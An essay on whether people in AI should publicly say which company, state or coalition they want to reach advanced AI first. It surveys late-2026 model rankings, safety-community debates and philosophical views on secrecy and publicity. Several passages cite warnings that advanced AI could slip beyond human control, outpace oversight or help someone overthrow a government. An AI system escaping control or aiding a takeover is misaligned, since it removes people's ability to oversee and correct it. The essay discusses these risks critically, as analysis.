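# Whether to say publicly which company, state or coalition should reach advanced AI first

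## The race to advanced AI and those who care who leads it

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above human level. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), powerful AI or superintelligence, though they usually reserve the last term for systems far beyond any human. The best models of late 2026 fell short of this definition. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The gap may close quickly. Paul Christiano, a veteran researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, said in a November 2026 interview that he saw a reasonable chance of systems much better than humans at almost everything within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz,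 who publishes a running commentary on AI, discusses the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to reach advanced AI first. Many people who follow this competition or work in it have a leadership preference, meaning they would prefer that a particular company, state or coalition get there before the others. Some only hold this preference, while others take jobs, make grants or draft laws because of it, and they do not always say why.

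### Where the leaders stood in late 2026

A lead is how far one actor is ahead of the next, in time or capability, and its size depends on what one measures. International Business Times' October 2026 article *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* treated four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) as the contenders and pointed out that none of them had defined what winning would mean. A high score on a public test brings in no revenue by itself, and a cheap model that businesses use every day may do worse than a rival on hard reasoning.

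Four companies released new models within ten days in November 2026, and different measures put different models first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Alibaba of China released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, and took first place from another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Astra then scored three points lower on that index, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, but tied with Fable on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested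 the new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and biology, and found Astra ahead overall but bad at software engineering.

The previous generation of models had split in the same way. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's model at 166 points on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a small lead. OpenAI's model was ahead on mathematics and Anthropic's on software.

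Public rankings leave out whatever companies keep private, though, so the true order of the leading companies is partly secret. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a report by the news site Axios.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. Baidu, like Alibaba, released a new model that November, and it published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. In December, the commentator Zvi assumed in *AI #197* that American firms' closed models had a large lead in capability, but this was a passing remark, not a measurement.

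### What being first might be worth

Power is the plainest reason to care who leads. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary, Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, somebody could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Whoever controlled such a system could try to make their advantage permanent. Leadership would matter even if AI changed the world only as much as industrialisation did. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recalls how countries outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to have no industry when their opponents did. He concludes that no small group in one country should dominate AI.

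A lead of a few months could also grow into a gap that nobody can close. Once AI systems do the work of AI researchers, the leader's systems help build successors that do it even faster. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter warning of a real risk that automated research would outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

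Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers a milder reason to be near the front, which he calls the Race to the Top. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes how it works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice. At Amodei's request, recruits who chose Anthropic for that practice tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and those companies then take more interest in it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put the case more bluntly in the title of a September 2026 piece, "You can't do safety from second place". The question came up again in Shapira's interview with the safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026).

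A lead also gives a company time for safety work. If its nearest rival is six months behind, it can stop making its models more capable for up to six months, move its people to that work, and still release first. A company in second place that does the same falls further behind.

The trouble is that the leads appear small. If the November scores are any guide, less than one release cycle separates the leading American companies, and if one paused, the next would soon take the lead. Theft could shorten a lead further. Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and then withheld it for safety, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen, and he names China as a likely thief. As for norms, Amodei himself concedes, according to Zvi, that a company can run the Race to the Top from second place. Zvi adds that a company that races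 to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

The deepest doubt is whether humans could control advanced AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November 2026 that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it shared its makers' aims. Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go as fast as they can. Many AI researchers share such worries. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

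If nobody can control the system, the winner of the race gains no power, so the first argument for caring who leads fails. The argument from time is weaker but still holds, because a careful leader might notice the danger and stop. It then depends on two guesses, that the leader is careful and that the lead is long enough to use.

### Who holds a preference, and what they can do about it

Researchers act on their preference about who should lead mainly by choosing an employer. A skilled engineer who thinks Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI can strengthen it by working there. One who no longer trusts either company can leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, when he quit Anthropic and said the two companies were racing to create something that could destroy the human race. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, notes that researchers had resigned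 with similar warnings for years, but that Coxon's reached far more people.

Funders can invest in a company, pay for safety research that it will use, or pay for work on a treaty to stop everyone. Since 19 November 2026, the public has also been able to invest in Anthropic by buying shares. The company raised \$81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

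Company leaders decide how fast their laboratories develop AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" drew endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest laboratories within nine hours. In November Amodei delayed the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, though smaller research runs continued. Such a delay tests how much a company wants to be first, because it gives up some of the company's lead.

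Officials have the strongest tools. They can restrict chip exports, award contracts, or forbid a training run where the law allows it. Amodei has asked Congress to give the government authority to block training or releases, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of 20 years. Neither proposal specifies who should lead, but a rule can still favour some companies over others. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that startups, unlike giant companies, cannot absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan.

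Citizens can vote, choose which products to pay for, and march. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

### The dispute within the safety community

The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, advocates and company staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI, disagrees about whether anyone should lead the race. In October 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided the community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should therefore build it first. Camp B wants nobody to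 race. Its members argue that the outcome would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

Tegmark told the camps apart by which statements they signed. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. When Tegmark offered the heads of the American frontier companies a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, none signed. But a missing signature is weak evidence of what a person believes. An employee of one top company told Tegmark that he would have signed but feared for his career, and a commenter from OpenAI refused because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and a ban might drive the work into secrecy.

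The reply *Plan 1 and Plan 2* rejects the division as counterproductive and instead sorts people by what they work on. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race together and build superintelligence later, when they can do it safely. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. People working on one plan can still want the other to succeed. The essay estimates, without giving figures, that Plan 2 receives far more money, and concludes that even people who place more hope in Plan 2 may do more good by putting extra effort into Plan 1. It also describes a less sincere group, who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must win because they are the safest. It warns that a question like Tegmark's could push sincere people working on Plan 2 to side with that group.

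The essay is right that Plan 2 doesn't require favouring one developer, since safety techniques can help them all. But a commenter pointed out a case where the plans conflict. Someone who has given up on stopping the race, and who trusts one company's caution most, has a reason to want that company to go faster.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended something close to that position a year later in "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition Zvi quotes, it demands that companies which take the alignment problem seriously stop whether or not their rivals do, and that countries do the same. It also demands that worried employees quit even if they think their own company is morally better than its competitors, so preferring that company to lead would not be a reason to stay.

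Alexander argues, in Zvi's summary, that a global pause, his Plan A, would be best but probably will not happen. A large share of the futures in which humanity survives therefore comes from Plan C, his name for everything short of a pause. In the version Vitalik describes, the careful companies widen their lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes truly dangerous, use the lead to work on safety, and release an aligned system at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. He argues that SURA ruins Plan C by taking careful people out of the careful companies, in exchange for a better chance at Plan A. Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90% chance of success. In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka found it wild to stake everything on solving alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

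Zvi agrees that Plan A may well fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone carried it out. But he disagrees about the effect of one more resignation. He thinks people who quit while raising the alarm help bring about a pause, and that a moderate number of them probably wouldn't hurt Plan C. He also thinks it is wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway.

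Geoffrey Irving (2026) also attacked the argument, writing in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had criticised a straw man version of stopping. Irving argued that a company can pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff. Vitalik objected on moral grounds. He wrote that Plan C and open American chauvinism differ in tone, but both amount to the good side speeding up before the bad side gets there, and anyone who believes himself good can use the same reasoning.

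The two sides disagree about how likely a pause is and how much a short lead can improve safety, and nobody has settled either question. People who are hopeful that a lead would improve safety have a strong reason to care which company holds it, while the leader's identity hardly matters to those who think alignment is hopeless under race conditions.

Some go further and hold that no actor should be first. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* treats the industry as a single project to make humans obsolete, and blames the companies for persuading Washington that nobody can stop it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi concludes that superintelligence should not be built, because every plan he knows for life after it either hands control to the machines or looks at least as bad. On this view, naming a favourite is a mistake because it concedes that somebody will build it.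 But an opponent of the race can still think some winners worse than others. A commenter on Tegmark's post had given up hope of building it before someone evil did and now supported Camp B, which opposes the race, but still worked on making Camp A less dangerous in case Camp B failed.

All of these people have to decide when to say publicly which actor they would prefer to reach advanced AI first. The case for saying so is that the people who will live with the result may be entitled to know who is working towards it, that outsiders can judge a bet better when they know the reasoning behind it, and that someone who hides a preference may lose everyone else's trust if it comes to light. However, declaring a favourite may provoke rivals and governments into moving faster, and the reasons given for the choice may contain information that helps someone to do harm.

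## What it means to state a preference, and what it means to keep one private

A leadership preference is someone's judgment about which of two or more actors should reach advanced AI first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes preferences in general as comparisons made by an agent, who may be a person or a group, whereas a word like "good" evaluates a single thing. So "Anthropic is a responsible company" doesn't by itself express a leadership preference, because it doesn't compare Anthropic with another actor. A preference stated by a company's employee is the employee's own and may differ from the company's.

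### Forecasts, approval, help and racing

Forecasting who will probably win is different from preferring that they win. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the AI industry, weighs Google's chips, talent and data, and calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call". Someone who would hate to see either company win could agree with that forecast. A person might also prefer an international public project to any company, yet think that governments will never set one up.

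Preferring one company is also different from approving of it. A person can think OpenAI and Anthropic are both reckless and still prefer the one that seems less so, or admire both and have no preference between them.

A person can help an actor without wanting it to lead. An engineer might join the safety team of the company she trusts least because she thinks a careful person can do the most good there, while hoping that a rival reaches advanced AI first. Many people also prefer one actor but do nothing to help it.

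Wanting an actor to be ahead is different from thinking it should race. A lead can grow because the actor in front speeds up or because the one behind slows down. Someone who wants Anthropic ahead of xAI could support a law that slows both companies if it slows xAI more. Someone who favors fast progress might want every company to race and not care who wins.

A speaker's public arguments are a poor guide to which of these views they hold. Zvi has argued for rules that would make it harder for China to catch up with the United States, on the premise that America should build superintelligence first. As one reader explained, Zvi rejects that premise but was addressing people who accepted it.

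### What a preference can leave open

The weakest preference a speaker can state is "A rather than B", which ranks two actors and leaves open what the speaker thinks of everyone else, or of nobody building advanced AI at all. The absolute version, "A should be first", puts A above every alternative, including a halt. Suppose someone's first choice is a halt, her second is Anthropic winning, and her last is OpenAI winning. She can truthfully say she would rather Anthropic won than OpenAI, but a listener who assumes somebody has to win may take her for a supporter of Anthropic's plans.

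One way to prevent this is to make the preference conditional, as in "if nobody can stop the race, then A." But anyone who gains from the race has a reason to claim that the condition already holds. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety community argues, warned that many people will have strong incentives to claim that the only choices left are to beat an adversary to AGI or to give up and hope the adversary changes course. The commenter didn't think there was enough evidence to be confident that this was true. A conditional preference is therefore clearer if its holder also says what would show that nobody can stop the race.

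Speakers can also state a preference by naming an actor or by naming the qualities they want in one. Erich Grunewald, in the discussion under *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI*, gave opacity, state censorship and state control of the media as reasons not to prefer that China develop AGI. A listener who hears these reasons, rather than just "not China", can infer that they would also count against a secretive American project and would weaken if a Chinese developer became more open.

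### Putting a number on it

Most people who state a preference leave out its strength. One LessWrong post estimated it in years. Its writer guessed that if Anthropic reached recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better versions of themselves, the outcome would be about as safe as if Google DeepMind, the next-best company, got there two years later. The writer gave similar figures for seven other companies, called them "vibes", and later posted a much shorter set.

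| Company | Extra time needed to be as safe as Anthropic, first guess | Later guess | First guess divided by later guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 years | 4 months | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2.5 years | 4 months | 7.5 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.5 years | 4 months | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 3 years | 6 months | 6 |
| Z.ai | 4 years | 6 months | 8 |
| xAI | 5 years | 12 months | 5 |
| Alibaba | 5 years | 12 months | 5 |
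| Meta | 6 years | 12 months | 6 |

Unlike a ranking, an exchange rate like this requires the writer to admit that the rival should win on some terms. If two years is the right figure, then DeepMind reaching advanced AI in 2030 is better than Anthropic reaching it in 2027.

It also limits how much racing the preference can justify. Suppose DeepMind would otherwise get there in 2029, and a great push could get Anthropic there first, in 2026. By the writer's figures, Anthropic in 2026 is only as good as DeepMind in 2028, which is worse than DeepMind in 2029, so the push does harm. By the later figures, any push that brings the date forward by more than four months does harm, even if it changes the winner from DeepMind to Anthropic. So someone can sincerely prefer Anthropic and still have almost no reason to want it to hurry.

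The writer points out that the method works whatever one thinks the chance of catastrophe is. An optimist and a pessimist can both say two years, because the figure only compares the difference between the companies with the value of waiting. Let *q* be how much safer the outcome is with Anthropic than with DeepMind at the same date, and let *s* be how much safety one more year of research adds. If every year adds the same amount, the exchange rate is *q* divided by *s*, so two years means that the difference in safety between the companies is twice what a year of research adds.

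So two things could change the figure. The writer might learn that DeepMind is more careful than it looked, which lowers *q*. Or safety research might speed up, which raises *s* and lowers the exchange rate even if nobody's opinion of the companies has changed.

It is hard to tell these two judgments apart in the later guesses. If only the value of a year had changed, every figure would have shrunk by the same factor. The figures shrank by factors of between five and eight, and dividing all the first guesses by six gives the later ones to within two months. The writer may therefore have kept roughly the same opinion of the companies and come to value a year of research six times as much. But the writer may equally have decided that the companies are much more alike than they seemed, and gave no reason for the change. Others can check a figure like this only if the writer states both judgments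 behind it.

The figures also cover only safety. They leave out what each company would do with its power and what people lose by waiting longer for new medicines.

### A preference about leaders, stated as one about countries

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that developers who didn't know whether a powerful system was safe might release a dangerous one, or hold back one that they should release, "e.g. to beat China". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post asked to be left out of Aschenbrenner's "we". If Aschenbrenner meant that Xi Jinping shouldn't become a god-emperor, the commenter wrote, he should say so.

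Assuming humanity survives, the commenter would strongly prefer that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk had the most influence over how AGI is used, rather than Xi or another leading candidate in China. But the commenter thought "I hope China doesn't develop AI before the US!" was an imprecise and harmful way to express this preference, because it encourages hostility towards a whole people.

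These are two complaints, and the one about imprecision is valid even if the sentence offends nobody. The commenter's preference is about who controls advanced AI, while the sentence is about which country builds it first. The two are equivalent only if whoever builds it first stays in control. A government could seize a company's system, or a thief could copy it. The preference also doesn't rank Altman, Hassabis and Musk, so it doesn't help anyone choose between their companies. And it assumes that humanity survives, a condition missing from the sentence about countries.

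*Careless talk on US-China AI competition* makes a similar complaint about a newsletter's August 2023 report that the two countries were competing for AI chips. The post argues that companies were doing most of the competing, and that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's. It asks whether "China" means the government, the companies or the economy. One reply defended the shorthand, arguing that American companies pay American taxes, obey American rules and would give their country an advantage in a conflict, so their success is in a real sense America's. Another reply cited export controls and subsidies as evidence that governments matter more than the post acknowledged.

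The replies show that a preference between countries can mean any of several definite things, and a speaker who cares about one of them can easily name it. "I don't want the Chinese government to control the first superintelligence" is hardly longer than the sentence the commenter disliked, and a listener can agree with it without wishing Chinese people ill.

### A job that says too much

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worries that when people who care about safety join an AI company, outsiders will overestimate how much they endorse the company and will trust it too much. He therefore explains how much endorsement his own move implies.

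It implied some preferences. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because he thought it had a better attitude to safety and values closer to his. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, although he was less sure of this than he would like.

But he was more worried about misaligned AI than most people at Anthropic seemed to be, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in the disaster. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race, but he didn't conclude that it should shut down unilaterally and immediately.

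Carlsmith also separates helping a company from approving of it. He knew safety researchers at institutions he thought were more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thought they were right to work there. So in deciding whether to join Anthropic, he gave more weight to whether his own work there would do good than to whether the company was good for the world.

Carlsmith's post never quite says who should reach superintelligence first. He compares Anthropic with its competitors as a place to work, and a world that has Anthropic in it with one that doesn't. Neither comparison requires Anthropic to finish first. He could think the world is better off with a careful company near the front, where it can share safety research and support regulation, and still have no firm view about who should win. Although he doesn't say so, his remarks about Anthropic's attitude to safety suggest that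 he would rather it won than some of its rivals.

One unpersuaded commenter read Carlsmith's post as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith simply gave the arguments different weights. They could argue about whether his reasons were good enough because he had given them.

### Ways of not stating a preference

A person who has stated no preference may not have one. He may have compared the companies and found them equal, or never compared them. Or he may expect that nobody will be able to control superintelligence and think it makes no difference who builds it. He can say any of this openly.

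A person who has a preference can decline to say what it is. "I'd rather not tell you which company I want to lead" leaves the listener ignorant of the preference but aware that it is being withheld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* distinguishes ignorance from error by contrasting not knowing the capital of Estonia with wrongly believing that it is Riga. *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), a paper on Kant's ethics, argues that letting someone remain ignorant is a form of reticence that deceives nobody and may be permissible.

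Concealing a preference means trying to keep others from noticing that it exists. It doesn't require a false statement. A funder that favours Anthropic could truthfully announce that it supports researchers at five companies, so that people will think it neutral. Philosophers call this paltering, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a way of deceiving.

Silence is harder to judge. In a commentary on "Confidentiality Concerns", P. Aarne Vesilind argues that saying nothing isn't deception, because deception presumes that people expected the information to be shared. According to James Edwin Mahon's review of *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Thomas Carson similarly thinks that withholding information can be deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Carson's example is a tax adviser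 who doesn't tell her client about an exemption. Mahon isn't convinced, because an adviser can fail in her duty without intending to make her client believe anything false. On Carson's view, a private citizen may keep quiet about a favourite company, but a consultant hired by a government to compare the companies may not.

The simplest case is denial, as when someone who wants Anthropic to lead says "I have no favourite". Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, gives four conditions that he thinks are enough for a lie on any reasonable definition: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, he intends to deceive, and he assures the listener, at least implicitly, that it is true. A funder who denies his preference to a grant applicant, hoping she will believe him, meets all four conditions.

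The risks of provoking rivals and of revealing something dangerous are reasons to keep information from spreading, and declining to answer already does that. Falsely denying a preference also misleads people, who may rely on the denial when they choose a job or apply for a grant, and who may later stop trusting the speaker. Reasons for secrecy don't show that these harms are acceptable.

Refusing to answer can reveal that a preference exists. If a funder says "no favourites" whenever he has none and "no comment" whenever he has one, then "no comment" shows that he has a favourite. He can avoid this by always refusing to answer, even when he has no favourite, and by announcing that policy before anyone asks.

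Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch's *The onion test for integrity* offers a way to check such a policy. A person or organisation passes if each layer of what it tells people hides the layer beneath without misleading anyone about it. Someone who says "I keep my health private" passes if they later turn out to have diabetes, but fails if they turn out to be a cocaine dealer, because nobody could have guessed that the privacy covered that. A funder could pass by saying, "We have views on which companies are safer, and we don't publish them." Messinger and Critch concede that refusing to confirm or deny won't always be enough to protect a secret.

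A diplomat may be unable to keep a preference private by staying silent, if even a standing refusal to comment would set off speculation. Perhaps he could justify falsely denying that he has one, but he would have to show that the danger was serious and that no form of silence would work. His listeners' expectations might also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Carson's example of two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their best price, and who each know that the other does it. On Carson's account they aren't lying, because neither is vouching for what he says. But people who ask a research funder whether it has a favourite don't normally expect a bluff.

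### When conduct reveals a preference

Even someone who says nothing has to act, and others will draw conclusions from those actions. According to revealed preference theory, a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so anyone who consistently chose to strengthen Anthropic would by definition prefer it. Beck (2024) argues against this theory in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. A common objection to the theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A person who buys Anthropic shares may want the company to lead, or may dislike it but expect the share price to rise.

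Conduct is better evidence of a preference when ordinary explanations don't account for it. If an engineer turns down a job making OpenAI's models more capable and takes the same job at Anthropic for less money, the choice is hard to explain without some preference between the two companies. The same goes for a funder who pays, year after year, for work that only one company will use. But neither choice shows how strong the preference is, or whether the person making it would rather nobody built advanced AI.

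Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is weaker evidence of a preference about who wins, because it has many other explanations. He thought his background suited the work and that he would learn a great deal. He also told commenters that he planned, for the time being, to accept shares in Anthropic, partly so he could give money away and partly for his own security and his family. Someone who knew only that he had taken the job could easily have inferred a much stronger wish to see Anthropic win than he expressed in writing.

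Declining to discuss a preference doesn't keep it secret once conduct has made it obvious. A funder whose grants all help one company can refuse to comment, but applicants and rival companies will guess how strong the preference is and what it depends on.

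## Whether the people affected are entitled to know

A funder who quietly helps one company stay ahead is helping to decide something for billions of people who have never heard of him. On one view he owes them an explanation, because power over other people is legitimate only if those people can examine it. Used as an argument for stating leadership preferences, this view has four premises:

1. Which actor reaches advanced AI first will affect everyone.
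2. Anyone who helps decide which actor that is exercises power over other people.
3. People who exercise power over others must be able to justify it to them in public.
4. Nobody can justify a preference in public while hiding it.

If all four premises are true, people who help decide who leads should say which actor they prefer. But every premise has exceptions, so the argument applies to far fewer people than it seems to.

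### From a private hope to a risk for others

The leader's identity matters most if the leader will be able to control what it builds. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that in a secret project, a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy. It also predicts that a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would settle questions such as whose side the systems should take if the company and the government disagreed. The answers would depend on who was in the lead, and they would affect everyone.

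But the essay's writer no longer believes that the way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI is for good people to build it first. The writer now thinks that in a chaotic race, good people would be tempted to abuse their power too. If so, whether anyone can check the winner matters more than which company wins.

People aren't entitled to an explanation of a decision just because it affects them. A new café may put the one across the road out of business, but its owner doesn't owe her competitor an account of her plans. Advanced AI is different because it could kill people and nobody can opt out of the risk.

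William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, defines racing in a way that shows how a preference can lead to such a risk. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines Alice, who is considering an action that would be bad for everyone else, such as training a new model before she has finished testing the last one. She goes ahead because it improves her chance of beating Bob and because she thinks the world will be better off if she wins. By Saunders's definition, she is racing, even if nothing she does makes Bob go any faster.

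Alice's preference is her whole justification for the risk, so the people who bear the risk have good reason to ask about it. Someone who only hopes that Alice wins puts nobody at risk. This suggests that a leadership preference becomes other people's business when someone relies on it to justify putting them at risk, not merely when the person who holds it has influence.

Those people therefore need to know more than the name of the preferred actor. Saunders thinks some Western companies would be more responsible with dangerous technology than others, but he is unsure how big the difference is and thinks it could change. He is afraid of an authoritarian state developing the technology, but more afraid that the West and China will both cut corners to beat each other. Someone else could share both of his preferences but think they justify a full-speed race, because that person would accept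 more risk to get the preferred winner.

### Kant's test

The best-known version of the third premise comes from the second appendix to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it his hypothetical publicity test. Under this test, an action that bears on other people's rights is unjust if the person acting couldn't make its maxim (the policy behind it) public, either because announcing it would defeat its purpose or because everyone would then oppose it. Kant thought only an injustice that threatened everyone could provoke such opposition.

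One of Kant's examples resembles the AI race. A state is worried about a neighbour that has grown powerful, and plans to attack before the neighbour does. If it announced this policy, the stronger neighbour would strike first, so the announcement would bring about the attack the state feared. Kant concludes that the policy is unjust.

Nobody can announce the maxim "I will help company A stay ahead and not say so" without breaking it. That doesn't make it unjust, because the same is true of "I will throw Anna a surprise party and not tell her," and there is nothing unjust about surprise parties. A fairer version leaves out the name: "When I think one company is safer than the others, I will help it stay ahead without saying which it is." Someone could publish that maxim and still follow it.

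A policy of keeping quiet about which company one favours fails Kant's test if announcing the policy would defeat its purpose. Whether it would depends on the reason for the secrecy. Suppose a funder secretly favours company A, and researchers at company B show him their unpublished safety work because they think he is neutral. If he announced his policy, they would stop, since he might pass their work to A. The policy works only if they don't know about it, so it fails the test. Now suppose an engineer at A doesn't say which company she hopes will get there first, because she doesn't want to argue with friends at B. She could announce her policy and go on doing the same job, so it passes.

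Opposition is harder to judge. Kant's condition is that everyone would object, so controversy alone doesn't make a policy unjust. Company B would object to this one, and so would people who want nobody to race, but A's shareholders would not.

Kant pointed out that a policy can pass his test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. A company far ahead of its rivals would lose nothing by announcing that it meant to dominate the world. The test also puts weaker parties at a disadvantage. Kant used it to argue that rebelling against a tyrant is wrong, since rebels have to conspire in secret, while the tyrant can openly threaten to execute their leaders. By the same reasoning, an employee who secretly collects evidence that her company is dangerous would be acting unjustly and the company would not. This is a reason to treat failing the test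 as a warning sign rather than as proof of injustice.

Kant's test also doesn't show that people should state their preferences, because it concerns only what they *could* say publicly. The engineer at A passes because she could announce her policy, but it doesn't follow that she has to.

The American political philosopher John Rawls set a related condition for moral rules. As Brad Hooker summarises it in *Publicity in morality* (2010), the rules must be suitable to be widely known, explicitly recognised, taught to children and used by people to justify themselves to one another. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires. *Secret Government* (2021), a book on publicity in politics, describes a demanding version in which everyone in a perfectly just society must have access to Rawls's main work, *A Theory of Justice*.

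But Rawls's condition applies to rules, and a preference about who should lead usually comes from applying a rule. A funder could publish the rule "we help the companies that let outsiders inspect their models" without saying which companies currently qualify. That would satisfy the condition, though outsiders might struggle to check whether the funder was following the rule.

### Could it be right to keep the public in the dark?

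Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, denied that all moral rules must be public. Utilitarians judge an action by how much happiness it produces, and secrecy can change that amount, so Sidgwick thought an action could be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality. A funder might believe that open support for A would scare B into cutting its safety testing, while secret support would give A three more months to test. On Sidgwick's view, the funder should keep his support secret if he is right about these effects and the secret is safe.

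De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick with a series of examples in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (also published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013). In one, a soldier with two small children has deserted, and the penalty is life in prison. Only one or two trustworthy people know. The general moves him to a job behind the lines, has the records destroyed and orders everyone to keep silent. If the army learned that fathers could desert without punishment, it would fight worse, so the general couldn't defend his decision in public. But since nobody finds out, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker.

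Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, called this sort of thing "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves describe him as having in mind white administrators who sit in cane chairs and debate how best to rule the natives, whom they never consult. Since nobody present would contradict them, the administrators easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

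A few funders and researchers could hold a similar meeting about AI and agree that company A should win and that the public wouldn't understand why. Some of them may own shares in A. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this kind of danger is real, which is one reason they want openness in most cases. People who manipulate others can't ask them what they think of the plan, so they miss mistakes that an open discussion would catch. Most people also dislike the thought of being misled about the rules they live by, particularly by people in positions of trust, such as politicians and doctors.

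Hooker, who defends a different form of consequentialism, thinks the general's kind of secrecy is wrong even when it does the most good. In his theory, people should follow the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it, and such a code has to be public. But the code also includes a rule about preventing disasters, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this rule can justify secrecy. They imagine an army of soldiers who can follow only the simplest rules, such as "stay at your post until ordered to retreat". One soldier, a genius, correctly sees that his position is hopeless and runs. A television crew asks him why. If he answered honestly, the other soldiers would learn to run whenever they felt afraid and the country would fall, so he may have to lie to prevent a disaster.

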